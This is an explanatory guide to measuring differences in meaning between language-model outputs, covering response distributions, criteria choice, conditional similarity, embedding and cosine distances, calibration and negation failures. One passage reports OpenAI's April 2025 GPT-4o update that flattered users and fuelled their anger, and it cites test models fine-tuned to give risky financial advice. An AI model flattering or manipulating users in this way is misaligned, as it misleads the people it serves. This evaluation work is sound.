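# How to measure the difference in meaning between two open-ended model outputs

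## What can differ between two outputs, and what to decide before measuring

A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers. Often only the wording differs, but sometimes the substance does too. People who test language models need to tell these cases apart, and with open-ended text such as advice or explanations, they can't do it by checking whether two strings match.

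A *measure* is any procedure that scores how much two texts, or two sets of texts, differ. Evaluators mostly use four kinds: distances between embeddings, optimal transport, scoring by a language model, and ratings by people. Whichever they pick, they first have to decide what kind of difference should count.

### One answer is one draw

The *response distribution* of a prompt is the set of probabilities with which a model, under fixed settings, gives each possible answer to it. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, write $p_x(y)$ for the probability that prompt $x$ produces answer $y$. For an answer of $L$ tokens it is the product of the probabilities at each step:

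$$p_x(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\,x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before it. The whole distribution is too large to write out, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ possible answers of exactly 100 tokens.

Evaluators estimate the distribution of a model's answers by sampling. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) fix the model, the prompt and the decoding settings, such as temperature, which control how random the sampling is. They then run the prompt $N$ times, each time in a new session with no earlier context. If answer $i$ comes up $n_i$ times, its estimated probability is $n_i/N$.

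Comparing two texts is a different task from comparing two sets of texts. Two texts are enough to check whether an edited leaflet still gives the original advice. But you can't learn much about whether a model has changed from one answer before and one after, because, as Rauba and colleagues point out, any difference between two single answers could come from the randomness of sampling alone. A model that advises stopping a drug in one run out of ten will contradict itself in about 18 of every 100 pairs of runs, even if the prompt stays the same.

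Exact wordings are also the wrong unit for most purposes. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". The model may assign these sentences quite different probabilities, but a patient would hear the same recommendation. Garcia-Lorite and Merino map answers of equivalent meaning to a single outcome before counting. They did this by hand in their experiments, and they treat the mapping as a part of the measurement that needs validation like any other. Two evaluators who group the same answers differently will get different distributions from the same model.

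### Three uses, and the basic tools

Evaluators measure differences in meaning for three main purposes. A *sensitivity analysis* tests how much outputs change when the evaluator alters the input in a specified way. A *consistency test* checks whether a model's answers to repeated or paraphrased questions mean the same thing. A *drift check* compares a model's behaviour before and after a change to its weights or serving conditions, such as fine-tuning (further training on new data).

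The mathematics is much the same in each case, but the uses differ in the result the evaluator hopes for. Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity as a non-negative discrepancy between two output distributions, where the change can be in the input or in the system. Rewording a question shouldn't change the advice, but adding that the patient is pregnant should change the advice about some blood-pressure drugs. Garcia-Lorite and Merino sort prompt changes into close rewordings, plausible user interactions, demographic details and stress scenarios, and they note that a measure of distributional change can't by itself determine whether the change is desirable.

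The simplest measures are *word-overlap scores*. BLEU, from machine translation, and ROUGE, from summarisation, count the words and short word sequences that two texts share. They take little compute and are easy to inspect, but they don't count synonyms as matches.

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, and an *encoder* is the model that produces it, typically after training that places texts with related meanings close together. *Cosine distance* is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. If $e(a)$ and $e(b)$ are the embeddings of texts $a$ and $b$,

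$$d(a,b)=1-\frac{\langle e(a),\,e(b)\rangle}{\lVert e(a)\rVert\,\lVert e(b)\rVert}$$

Cosine distance is 0 when the embeddings point the same way and grows with the angle between them. It is not strictly a metric, though many people call it one, because it does not obey the triangle inequality (going from $a$ to $c$ directly is never longer than going through $b$).

An *LLM judge* is a language model that an evaluator prompts to assess whether, or how much, two outputs differ, or to label each output separately. The evaluator can specify in the prompt which kind of difference matters, which is not possible with a word-overlap score.

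### Choosing the criterion

The *criterion* is the kind of difference the evaluator has decided to count. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot: "My blood pressure is normal now. Should I stop my tablets?" Six possible answers are:

- (A) "Keep taking your tablets, and ask your doctor at your next visit."
- (B) "Carry on with the medication and raise it with your doctor when you next go."
- (C) "Stop taking your tablets, and ask your doctor at your next visit."
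- (D) Answer A, followed by three paragraphs on side effects.
- (E) "I'm not able to give medical advice."
- (F) "Keep popping those tablets, champ, and take your appeal to the doctor at your next visit."

Whether an answer differs from A depends on the criterion:

| Answer | Recommended action | Medical facts stated | Tone (serious or joking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: paraphrase | same | same | same |
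| C: one word changed | **differs** | same | same |
| D: side effects added | same | **differs** | same |
| E: refusal | **differs** (no action given) | same | same |
| F: joke | same | same | **differs** |

Which answer is furthest from A depends on the column chosen. C differs from A by only one word, yet it is the answer most likely to hurt the patient. B shares few words with A, but replacing A with B would have no practical effect. A word-overlap score therefore rates C as closer to A than B is, which is the wrong order if the effect on the patient is what matters. Embedding distances also have trouble with reversed meanings.

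Sorting the answers by refusal sets E apart, while sorting by length sets apart D and perhaps E. An evaluator might also care about confidence ("definitely keep taking them" against "you should probably keep taking them") or stance, meaning which side an answer takes on a disputed question. Forcing the model to reply in one word would make scoring easy but lose much of this information. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) observe in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* that two models can agree on the first token, a yes or a no, and still differ in how they hedge, justify or frame what follows.

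The criterion matters just as much for sets of answers. Suppose 100 runs return A 40 times, B 30 times, D 15 times, and C, E and F five times each. The evaluator rewords the question and gets A 20 times and B 50 times, with the other counts unchanged. A fifth of the answers now differ in exact wording, but the recommended actions are the same, because both samples contain 90 answers that say to continue, five that say to stop and five that give no advice. If five of the original A's had become C's instead, only a twentieth of the answers would differ in wording, but twice as many would advise stopping.

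*Testing for LLM response differences* (Acharyya and Priebe, 2025) describes the statistical version of this problem. Response distributions are often so sensitive to irrelevant changes in a query that a standard test of equality may find a difference between the responses to two questions that mean the same thing. The test correctly checks whether the distributions are identical, but the user wanted to know whether they are similar enough.

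The criteria also depend on who picks them. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), lay users who wrote evaluation criteria emphasised clarity, readability, format and tone, with less emphasis on technical correctness. A panel of lay users might object to the joke in F but overlook a wrong dose in D.

People also don't start with their criteria settled. Participants in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) needed criteria to grade outputs, but they had to grade outputs to work out their criteria, and they kept changing the criteria as they graded. This is called criteria drift. It is unclear how much of it is learning. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* suggests that people may partly be reacting to the peculiarities of the outputs they happen to see. Either way, it helps to read a batch of answers before fixing the criterion, and then to measure on a fresh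 batch. If the criterion changes between the "before" and "after" measurements of a drift check, the model will seem to have drifted even if it hasn't changed.

If an evaluator doesn't choose a criterion for comparing outputs, the choice of measure determines it. Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder*, compared themes that human researchers and three language models had drawn from the same clinical interviews. They embedded every theme description twice, once with a general-purpose encoder and once with StyleDistance, an encoder designed to capture linguistic style instead of content. They used cosine similarity on the same texts both times, but the two sets of scores measure different kinds of similarity.

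### Similarity in some respect

Deshpande, Jimenez and colleagues (2023), in *C-STS*, gave this point a formal version. Semantic textual similarity is an old task in language processing: rate how close two sentences are in meaning, with no further instruction. Deshpande and colleagues argue that the task may be ill-defined, because each rater has to guess which aspects of the sentences matter. If $c_1, c_2, \ldots$ are separate aspects and $\mathrm{sim}_{c_i}$ is the similarity in aspect $c_i$ alone, the overall rating of sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ is

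$$\mathrm{sim}(s_1,s_2)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sim}_{c_i}(s_1,s_2),\qquad \sum_i w_i=1$$

The weights $w_i$ belong to the rater, and nobody writes them down.

The six answers show how much the weights can hide. Give each "same" in the table a 1 and each "differs" a 0, and weight the three criteria equally. Then C, D, E and F all come out at 2/3. The answer that tells the patient to stop treatment is exactly as similar to A as the answer with a joke in it. Put 0.8 on recommended action and 0.1 on each of the others, and C and E fall to 0.2 while D and F rise to 0.9. (The formula assumes that the aspects don't overlap. Real ones often do, as with tone and confidence.)

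*C-STS* addresses this problem by naming one aspect and asking for similarity in that respect only, a task called conditional semantic textual similarity. The dataset has 18,908 examples built from pairs of image captions. For each pair, one worker wrote two conditions, one under which the captions are alike and one under which they are not. Different workers then rated the similarity under each condition from 1 to 5. For example, one caption describes a windsurfer skimming the water and the other a surfer riding a wave. The pair scores 5 under "the base of the object", since both people stand on a similar board, and 1 under "the way the object is propelled".

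Encoders did badly on this task. Researchers score it by Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree and which they usually multiply by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Encoders that scored between 84 and 88 on ordinary sentence similarity scored, without training on the conditional version, between 1 and 2 on it. A score that ignores the condition should be near 0, because almost every caption pair appears twice, once with a high rating and once with a low one. The best encoder reached 47.5 after training on the dataset, and GPT-4, the strongest language model that Deshpande and colleagues tried, reached 43.6.

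Some of the difficulty lay in the data. Tu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistically Conditioned Semantic Textual Similarity*, re-rated the 2,834 validation examples and ended up with a different label on 55% of them. The causes they found double as a guide to wording a criterion:

- Some aspects have only two values. Two captions either show the same number of people or they don't, and a five-point scale invites raters to invent shades in between. Tu and colleagues allowed only the two ends of the scale, plus the midpoint for "possibly equal".
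- Some aspects are vague. "The table" could mean its type, its size or its shape.
- Raters differ in how much they infer. A caption that mentions a toilet and a sink never says "bathroom", though most people would supply the word.
- Sometimes the information is missing. If a caption doesn't give the cat's colour, there is no right rating for "color of animal". Tu and colleagues removed 214 examples of this kind.

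All of these arise in the tablets example. "Recommended action" is close to a yes-or-no aspect, so a five-point scale would add noise. "Helpfulness" would be as vague as "the table". If the side effects in D sound alarming enough, a rater may infer that the patient should stop taking the tablets, so the evaluator must specify in the instructions whether raters can make that inference. E contains no recommended action, so the evaluator must decide whether to count that as a difference from A or exclude the pair from the comparison.

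Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025), in *Annotating Training Data for Conditional Semantic Textual Similarity Measurement*, used language models to rewrite the conditions and re-rate the training examples. They checked 300 examples by hand and judged 23% of the original human ratings inaccurate. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 55% from Tu and colleagues, who counted every label that changed under their tighter rules, even by a single point. Training the same model design on the corrected data raised its correlation with ratings that people had redone from about 70 to 74. So the poor early scores came in good part from loosely worded criteria and noisy labels, not only from weak encoders.

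An evaluator can sometimes tell an encoder which aspect of meaning to compare. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (Luo and Chatziafratis, 2026) tested this on customer messages labelled by emotion (how the customer feels) and intent (what the customer needs). Each test compared a message with one that shared its emotion and one that shared its intent. Encoders trained without instructions placed the message closer to the one that matched on the requested aspect in about half the cases, the rate expected if the request had no effect. An encoder trained with instructions did so nearly always. But the same encoder scored slightly below zero on a dataset where every pair of sentences comes with its own instruction. Luo and Chatziafratis speculate that instruction training teaches an encoder to shift all the embeddings in a task together, without picking out the words that the instruction concerns. Instructing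 an encoder is therefore more likely to work with one fixed criterion than with a criterion that changes from prompt to prompt.

The missing aspect is often present in the embedding but has too little weight. When Luo and Chatziafratis embedded news articles with ordinary encoders, a simple classifier could identify the country of the event from the embeddings with 94 to 96% accuracy, though the articles did not group well by country. General content can also remain in embeddings meant to capture only one aspect. In *Focusing Condition*, Cheng, Qian and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to describe a text in terms of one aspect and took embeddings from it. On a set of tweets with emotion labels, those embeddings still had an average cosine similarity of 0.763 to embeddings made without specifying an aspect. Their method for removing the general content raised the correlation on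 the *C-STS* data only from 36.2 to 37.9, so results without training on the task are still weak.

A simpler approach is to extract the aspect first and then compare. Tu and colleagues turned each condition into a question, had GPT-3.5 answer it for each caption in a word or phrase, and compared the embeddings of the short answers. These scores correlated better with the corrected labels (55.4) than the original human ratings did (49.2). For the tablets, one would ask of each answer "What does it tell the patient to do?" and compare "continue", "stop" and "nothing". All of these numbers come from *C-STS* captions, which average under 13 words, and an aspect is much easier to find in a caption than in a page of medical advice.

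### The objection to generic scores

Many practitioners would stop well before this point. In *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (hamel.dev, 2025), Hamel Husain argues that generic similarity scores are not useful in most applications. These include BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by their embeddings. Husain, who with Shreya Shankar has taught evaluation to more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, gives the example of an assistant for estate agents. It might suggest viewings that aren't available or confuse one type of client with another, and a similarity score would catch neither error. He recommends reading real outputs, finding the ways the product fails, and writing a pass/fail check for each important failure.

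hamel.dev's *Should I use “ready-to-use” evaluation metrics?* (2025) warns that a good score on an abstract quality can give false confidence, because it doesn't mean that the system works. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, the longer guide by Husain and Shankar, prefers pass/fail labels to five-point scales because raters disagree about adjacent points and tend to choose the middle. It also discourages complicated weighted totals, since a score can rise from 3.2 to 3.7 without anyone knowing what improved for users. This is the problem of the unrecorded weights again. Husain is surely right about the tablets question. The check "does the answer tell the patient to keep taking the tablets?" catches C and E and passes B, D and F, and no general similarity score is guaranteed to do the same.

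A pass/fail check finds only the changes that someone thought to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

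Comparisons with no fixed list of checks can find unexpected differences. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts and had a language model describe how the answers differed. One pair was a model before and after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The comparison found the expected harmful advice, but also found that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The same method found undocumented format changes between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

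Pope and colleagues add a safeguard against mistaking noise for a real difference. One language model proposes a difference based on a first batch of answers, and a second model has to use that description to work out which system wrote which answers to new prompts. To test the procedure, the researchers planted 36 different personas in a model. In every run, the procedure recovered the planted persona from at least one set of prompts on an unrelated theme.

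This evidence supports the reply only in part. Both groups used language models to describe the differences in words rather than relying on a similarity score alone, so their results support open-ended comparison, not cosine distance or ROUGE. A rise in cosine distance would hardly have helped OpenAI either, because the company intended the update to change the model's answers. Open-ended comparison can also miss differences. Kempf and colleagues tried a model that its makers had trained to assume its user was female, and their methods missed the assumption entirely because it almost never showed in the answers to those 1,000 prompts.

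Husain and Shankar's position is less absolute than the slogan. On hamel.dev they warn that using a classifier to pick outputs for review favours problems the classifier can already detect, and they advise including some randomly chosen outputs in every batch. They also let experienced practitioners use generic scores as "exploration signals" to decide which outputs a person should read next. It is still disputed how much of that reading a program can do. For the tablets, an evaluator could run the pass/fail check on every answer and an open-ended comparison on a sample. The check would catch a rise in answers like C. If the model began putting three paragraphs of side effects before the same sound advice, every answer would still pass, and only the comparison could reveal the change.

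## Measuring the distance between embeddings

Once a computer has turned each text into an embedding, it can compare millions of pairs quickly. An evaluator with thousands of answers can't read every pair, and asking a language model about each one takes time and money. Embedding distances can also detect paraphrases that word-overlap scores would miss.

### From two texts to one number

1. Choose an encoder and use it for every text in the comparison. Two encoders place the same text at unrelated coordinates, so a distance between an embedding from one and an embedding from the other means nothing.
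2. Check the encoder's input limit and split any longer text into chunks. Some software cuts off the excess without a warning, and a change in the last paragraph then has no effect on the score.
3. Pool the token vectors. Inside the encoder each token has its own vector, and pooling turns them into one vector for the whole text.
4. Normalise the result by dividing the vector by its own length, so that its new length is 1.
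5. Compute the cosine distance between the two vectors.

*Distance-to-Distance Ratio* (Qureshi, Rice and Wolpert, 2026) describes the two usual ways to pool token vectors into a single vector. Mean pooling averages the vectors of all $n$ tokens, $\mu=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i$. The other method keeps only the vector of a special token at the end of the text. This suits models that read from left to right, because only the last position can draw on everything before it. The pooling method should match the one used to train the encoder.

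For long texts, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, give a procedure that others can copy. They studied conversations between language models that ran for up to 1,000 rounds, and they embedded ten rounds at a time. They kept only the first 300,000 characters of the text, split them into chunks of 25,000, embedded each chunk separately, averaged the embeddings and rescaled the average to length 1. Tacheny (2026), in *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, works sentence by sentence and gives more weight to sentences close to the average of the whole text, so a lone sentence on a different subject counts for less.

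Averaging chunk embeddings can hide the change that matters. Suppose two answers have ten chunks each, nine of the chunks are the same in both, and any two different chunks have a cosine distance of 0.5. The cosine distance between the averaged embeddings is then only about 0.009. If the changed chunk contains the advice, the evaluator would do better to embed that chunk alone.

Some people use Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, in place of cosine distance. For vectors of length 1 the two are closely tied. If $\theta$ is the angle between $x$ and $y$,

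$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert y\rVert^2-2\langle x,y\rangle=2-2\cos\theta$$

so the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance. For example, the vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.96, a cosine distance of 0.04 and a squared Euclidean distance of 0.08. As Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, points out, one distance rises whenever the other does. Both therefore rank pairs in the same order, and a search for the nearest neighbours of a text returns the same neighbours with either.

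Unlike Euclidean distance, cosine distance is not a metric, because it can violate the triangle inequality. For three unit vectors at 0, 60 and 120 degrees, the cosine distance between each adjacent pair is 0.5, but the distance from the first to the third is 1.5, which is more than the sum of the other two. The corresponding Euclidean distances are 1, 1 and about 1.73, which satisfy the inequality.

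The identity also applies only to single pairs, so the two distances can rank sets of pairs differently when averaged. Suppose one set has cosine distances of 0 and 0.5, and another has 0.2 and 0.2. The first set has the larger average cosine distance (0.25 against 0.2), but the second has the larger average Euclidean distance (0.63 against 0.5). An evaluator who plans to compare averages should choose one distance before seeing the results.

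### Why 0.15 has no fixed meaning

A cosine distance of 0.15, or a cosine similarity of 0.85, indicates a close match with some encoders, but with others the two texts may have little in common.

Trained encoders crowd texts into a narrow part of the space, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. How high depends on the encoder. If an encoder spread its texts evenly over all directions, unrelated texts would have a cosine near 0, with a typical deviation of about 0.04 in 768 dimensions, a common embedding size.

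Tacheny measured the effect with six widely used encoders and 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. He rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Among pairs with a cosine near 0.8, the average human rating was 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another. People rated 24.5% of all the pairs 0.8 or higher. The table compares the encoders when a program accepts every pair with a cosine of at least 0.8. The second column is the Spearman correlation with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement.

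| Encoder | Rank agreement with people | Pairs accepted at 0.8 | Accepted pairs that people also rated 0.8 or more | The same after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet | 0.813 | 17.5% | 73.4% | 80.3% |
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.861 | 26.1% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| all-MiniLM | 0.819 | 26.9% | 63.9% | 85.0% |
| bge-base | 0.859 | 41.8% | 52.3% | 84.9% |
| e5-base | 0.864 | 82.6% | 29.6% | 84.7% |
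| gte-base | 0.854 | 84.5% | 29.0% | 82.8% |

The crowded encoders aren't worse at ranking. In fact e5-base agrees best with people about which pairs are more alike, even though a threshold of 0.8 lets through four fifths of everything. So the order of the scores carries information, but a threshold tuned for one encoder is useless for the next. (Switching encoders can also change whether a difference comes out as statistically significant.)

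Tacheny's remedy is calibration, which translates each encoder's cosine into the human scale. The simplest version fits an S-shaped curve to rated pairs,

$$g(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where $s$ is the raw cosine, and $a$ and $b$ are numbers fitted separately for each encoder. Tacheny fitted the curves on 5,749 pairs and tested them on the 1,379 others. The last column of the table gives the results at a calibrated threshold of 0.8. The encoders now behave much alike, and the average gap between the scores that two encoders give the same pair falls from 0.181 to 0.073. Some gap has to remain, because any two of the encoders put between 8% and 15% of comparisons in opposite orders, and a rising curve can't fix that.

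The calibrated scale generalizes only as far as the ratings used to calibrate it. Tacheny found that calibrated scores no longer matched human ratings on two datasets rated under different instructions, though the encoders stayed comparable with one another. To judge which distance between two pieces of medical advice is large, an evaluator needs ratings of medical advice made with the chosen criterion, not ratings of general sentence similarity.

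A baseline can also help interpret a raw distance. Kong and colleagues report that the last 500 rounds of their conversations lay at an average cosine distance of 0.192 from the first ten rounds. They describe this as close, but the number alone hardly supports that. Their comparison with people is more informative. They matched Reddit discussions with discussions between models by topic and length, and on average the human discussions moved 0.140 further from their openings than the model discussions did.

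### Does the cosine depend on accidents of training?

In 2024, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus of Netflix Research raised the more basic objection that, for some models, the cosine between two embeddings is arbitrary. Their argument, which Bouhsine sets out in order to answer it, concerns recommender systems that learn one vector for each user and one for each item, and use the inner product of the two to predict how much the user will like the item. If you double the first coordinate of every item vector and halve the first coordinate of every user vector, the cosines between items can change but every prediction stays the same. The training objective that Steck and colleagues analysed doesn't favour either version.

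But rescaling changes the cosines between items. Two items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Doubling the first coordinate moves them to (2, 1) and (2, −1), with a cosine of 0.6. Doubling the second coordinate instead gives a cosine of −0.6. The same two items can therefore look similar, unrelated or opposite, even though the recommender's predictions stay the same.

Bouhsine accepts the result but attributes the problem to the training method rather than the cosine. If training forces every item vector to have length 1, a coordinate can't be stretched, because that would change the vectors' lengths. The proof skips some special cases, but the conclusion holds when there are many items pointing in varied directions. Normalising only after training doesn't help, because the stretch has already altered the angles. According to Bouhsine, the encoders in the sentence-transformers family,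 which many evaluators use, normalise during training.

Another reason to doubt that the objection fully applies to text comparison is that it depends on having two sets of vectors, so that one can shrink while the other stretches. An encoder that embeds both texts with the same network produces only one set, and stretching a coordinate in that set would change the inner products.

Steck and colleagues are still right that a cosine reflects how the encoder was built as well as what the texts mean. Tacheny links the crowding of scores partly to training settings, citing e5-base, whose developers used a very low "temperature", a setting that controls how sharply training separates matching texts from others. A similar encoder trained with another temperature could produce a different range of cosines. For encoders trained on normalised vectors, though, the evidence is that such settings mostly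 affect the scale of the scores and leave the order of pairs largely intact.

### Matching token by token

BERTScore avoids squeezing each text into a single vector. It uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to give every token a vector that reflects the words around it. Each token in one text then takes its best match in the other. If $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the token vectors of texts $a$ and $b$,

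$$P=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_i \max_j \cos(a_i,b_j),\qquad R=\frac{1}{|b|}\sum_j \max_i \cos(a_i,b_j),\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the numbers of tokens. $P$ measures how much of $a$ has a counterpart in $b$, $R$ does the reverse, and $F$, which combines the two, is the usual score.

This helps with synonyms, because "tablets" can match "medication" even though they are spelled differently. It doesn't help much with reversals. Changing "Keep" to "Stop" in "Keep taking your tablets, and ask your doctor at your next visit" reverses the advice but leaves eleven of the twelve words the same. Even if "keep" and "stop" had a cosine similarity of only 0.6, and the other vectors didn't change, the score would be 0.97.

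### Reversed meanings

Nikiema, Djiré and colleagues (2025), in *How Small Transformation Expose the Weakness of Semantic Similarity Measures*, tested this kind of case directly. They took short descriptions of programming tasks from the question site Stack Overflow and edited them with an automatic tool. Some edits swapped words for synonyms, some swapped them for antonyms, and others added or removed a negation. The researchers also paired up unrelated descriptions. These are some of the average similarity scores, where 1 means identical:

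| Measure | Synonyms | Negation | Antonyms | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| BERTScore | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

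The four sentence encoders easily distinguish unrelated texts. But three of them, and BERTScore, rate a negated sentence as closer to the original than a version with synonyms. The fourth, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, scores the two almost the same. The BLEU row suggests that the encoders respond partly to shared words, since adding "not" leaves most of the words in place while swapping in synonyms replaces many of them.

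The test may be a little harsh. GPT-4o gave the synonym pairs only 0.72, so the tool probably changed the meaning of some sentences when it was supposed to preserve it. Also, "sort the list" and "do not sort the list" are similar in subject. But if the criterion is what the reader should do, rating them as similar is a serious error, and calibration can't fix it because an increasing function keeps every pair in the same order.

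Qureshi and colleagues ran a harder test on 500 passages from *Dracula* and *The Hacker Crackdown*. They replaced one, two or three words in each passage with either synonyms or random words. For example, "good relations" became "right relations" in the synonym version and "than relations" in the random one. With mean pooling, the cosines for the two kinds of edit were almost indistinguishable, even after three replacements. The passages averaged 46 words, so a single new word could hardly change the mean vector. The vectors came from a GPT-style language model, so the result is better evidence about those vectors than about encoders trained for similarity. The researchers also propose a measure that separated the edits better, but it works only for texts with the same number of tokens, which open-ended answers almost never have.

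### Does Euclidean distance fix the problem?

Nikiema and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity is largely to blame, at least for computer code. They report that switching to Euclidean distance improved results by 24 to 66% on the same embeddings. But the identity above implies that the switch shouldn't improve how pairs are ranked if the vectors have length 1.

Their own numbers settle the question. The 24 to 66% comes from CodeBERT, an encoder for programs, and these are its average similarity scores:

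| Pair of programs | Cosine | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|
| Small edit that changes what the program does | 0.999 | 0.758 |
| Surface edits, same behaviour | 0.998 | 0.688 |
| Same task in two programming languages | 0.992 | 0.595 |
| Different tasks | 0.966 | 0.331 |

The "improvement" is that scores dropped by 24% and 66% in the first and last rows. But they also dropped by 31% and 40% in the middle rows, where the programs do the same thing and the score should stay high. The order didn't change, so programs with altered behaviour still score above programs with the same behaviour, and the gap between them, which should run the other way, grew from 0.001 to 0.070.

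The inner product equalled the cosine to three decimals in every category, which suggests that the vectors had length 1. If so, switching to Euclidean distance can't have changed how any pairs ranked, only where their scores fell relative to fixed cut-offs. Nikiema and colleagues expected different programs to score below 0.3 and equivalent ones above 0.8. On the Stack Overflow descriptions, where the paper calls the gain negligible, the Euclidean version gave the reversed sentences the same similarity as before or a slightly higher one.

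Euclidean distance can rank pairs differently from cosine distance when the vectors aren't normalised, because it also depends on their lengths. An evaluator who tries it should judge it by whether it puts paraphrases closer together than reversals, not by whether the scores look lower.

### Shared words, different concepts

The pull of shared words also shows up without any artificial edits. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned models on hidden topics and tested methods for guessing the topic. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored each guess from 1 to 5. To check the judge, the researchers scored the guesses again with the cosine between OpenAI embeddings, stretched to the same range. These are some of the largest disagreements:

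| Guess | True topic | Judge | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halo | Halo Effect in Marketing | 1 | 3.54 |
| Mass gatherings | Mass | 1 | 3.03 |
| Expanding Brain Cells | Expanding Brain | 2 | 4.48 |
| Pythia | Oracle of Delphi | 5 | 2.73 |
| statistics | Confusion of Correlation and Causation | 4 | 1.63 |

"Halo" on its own is more likely to mean a video game or a ring of light than a marketing effect, but it got a middling embedding score because of the shared word. "Pythia" was a nearly perfect guess, since that was the title of the priestess who spoke as the oracle at Delphi, yet its embedding score was lower than that of "Halo". The judge also made mistakes, such as giving "statistics" a 4 when the answer was the confusion of correlation with causation. Its instructions reserved a 4 for closely related variants within the same specific domain, and that confusion is only a small part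 of the field of statistics.

Goel and colleagues picked these cases because the two measures disagreed. Across all the guesses, both measures led to the same conclusion about which methods worked best. Errors on single pairs can partly cancel out in an average, as long as they don't favour one of the methods. Goel and colleagues also used phrases of a few words, where one shared word is a large part of the text. A single word matters less in longer answers, though differences in writing style can still shift the embedding.

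### Evidence that the distance tracks meaning

Kong and colleagues provide the best evidence for embedding distance. Their study relied on it, so they tested whether it matched independent judgements of the conversations. They drew 200 pairs, spread evenly over the range of distances, from 1,500 stretches of conversation. Two evaluators rated the overall similarity in meaning of each pair from 1 to 5, without seeing the distances or knowing which models had written the text. The researchers told them not to rely mainly on shared wording.

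The evaluators were two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Their ratings fell as the distance grew, with Spearman correlations of −0.861 and −0.717 (−1 would be a perfect reversal). The two models agreed well with each other, at 0.782. No people rated the outputs, so the check shows only that embeddings agree with LLM judges. It would not reveal errors that embeddings and LLM judges share.

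This doesn't contradict the results on negation, because the studies tested different kinds of pairs. Nikiema and colleagues built sentences with the same subject and opposite meanings. Kong and colleagues sampled long stretches from 15 conversations among five different models, and about four fifths of the possible pairs came from two different models. Many of those pairs differ in subject, which encoders capture well. The distance correlated with the evaluators' ratings of topic overlap almost as strongly (−0.751 and −0.731). An encoder that registered only the topic could do well on this test but would still miss a change from "keep taking the tablets" to "stop".

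The same study also shows that gibberish can misleadingly raise or lower embedding distance. Kong and colleagues trained one model to produce more varied output, and the distance between its separate conversations rose significantly. When they read the transcripts, they found that each conversation had degenerated into its own repetitive gibberish. At a very high sampling temperature, Microsoft's Phi-4 used about 36 times as many different words and much of its output was incoherent, but the average distance between its conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02. A sudden jump or drop in embedding distance is a good reason to read some of the outputs.

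### Pointing an encoder at a criterion

Some newer encoders accept an instruction along with the text, such as "represent the action that this answer recommends". The results of Luo and Chatziafratis favour a fixed criterion, which for medical advice could be the recommended action.

It is less clear whether an instruction helps with negation. Luo and Chatziafratis tested only emotions and intents, and telling anger from worry is a different task from telling advice from its opposite. Nikiema and colleagues tested sentence encoders from 2024 or earlier, without instructions. Their results are a reason to suspect the encoders of 2025 and 2026, but don't show that those fail too.

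An evaluator can check an encoder with a few dozen groups of three texts: an answer, a paraphrase in different words, and a copy with the advice reversed by changing as few words as possible. The encoder passes a group if the paraphrase lies closer to the answer than the reversed copy does. Random guessing would pass half the time, and the averages from Nikiema and colleagues suggest that some older encoders could do worse. Running the test with and without the instruction shows whether the instruction changes the result.

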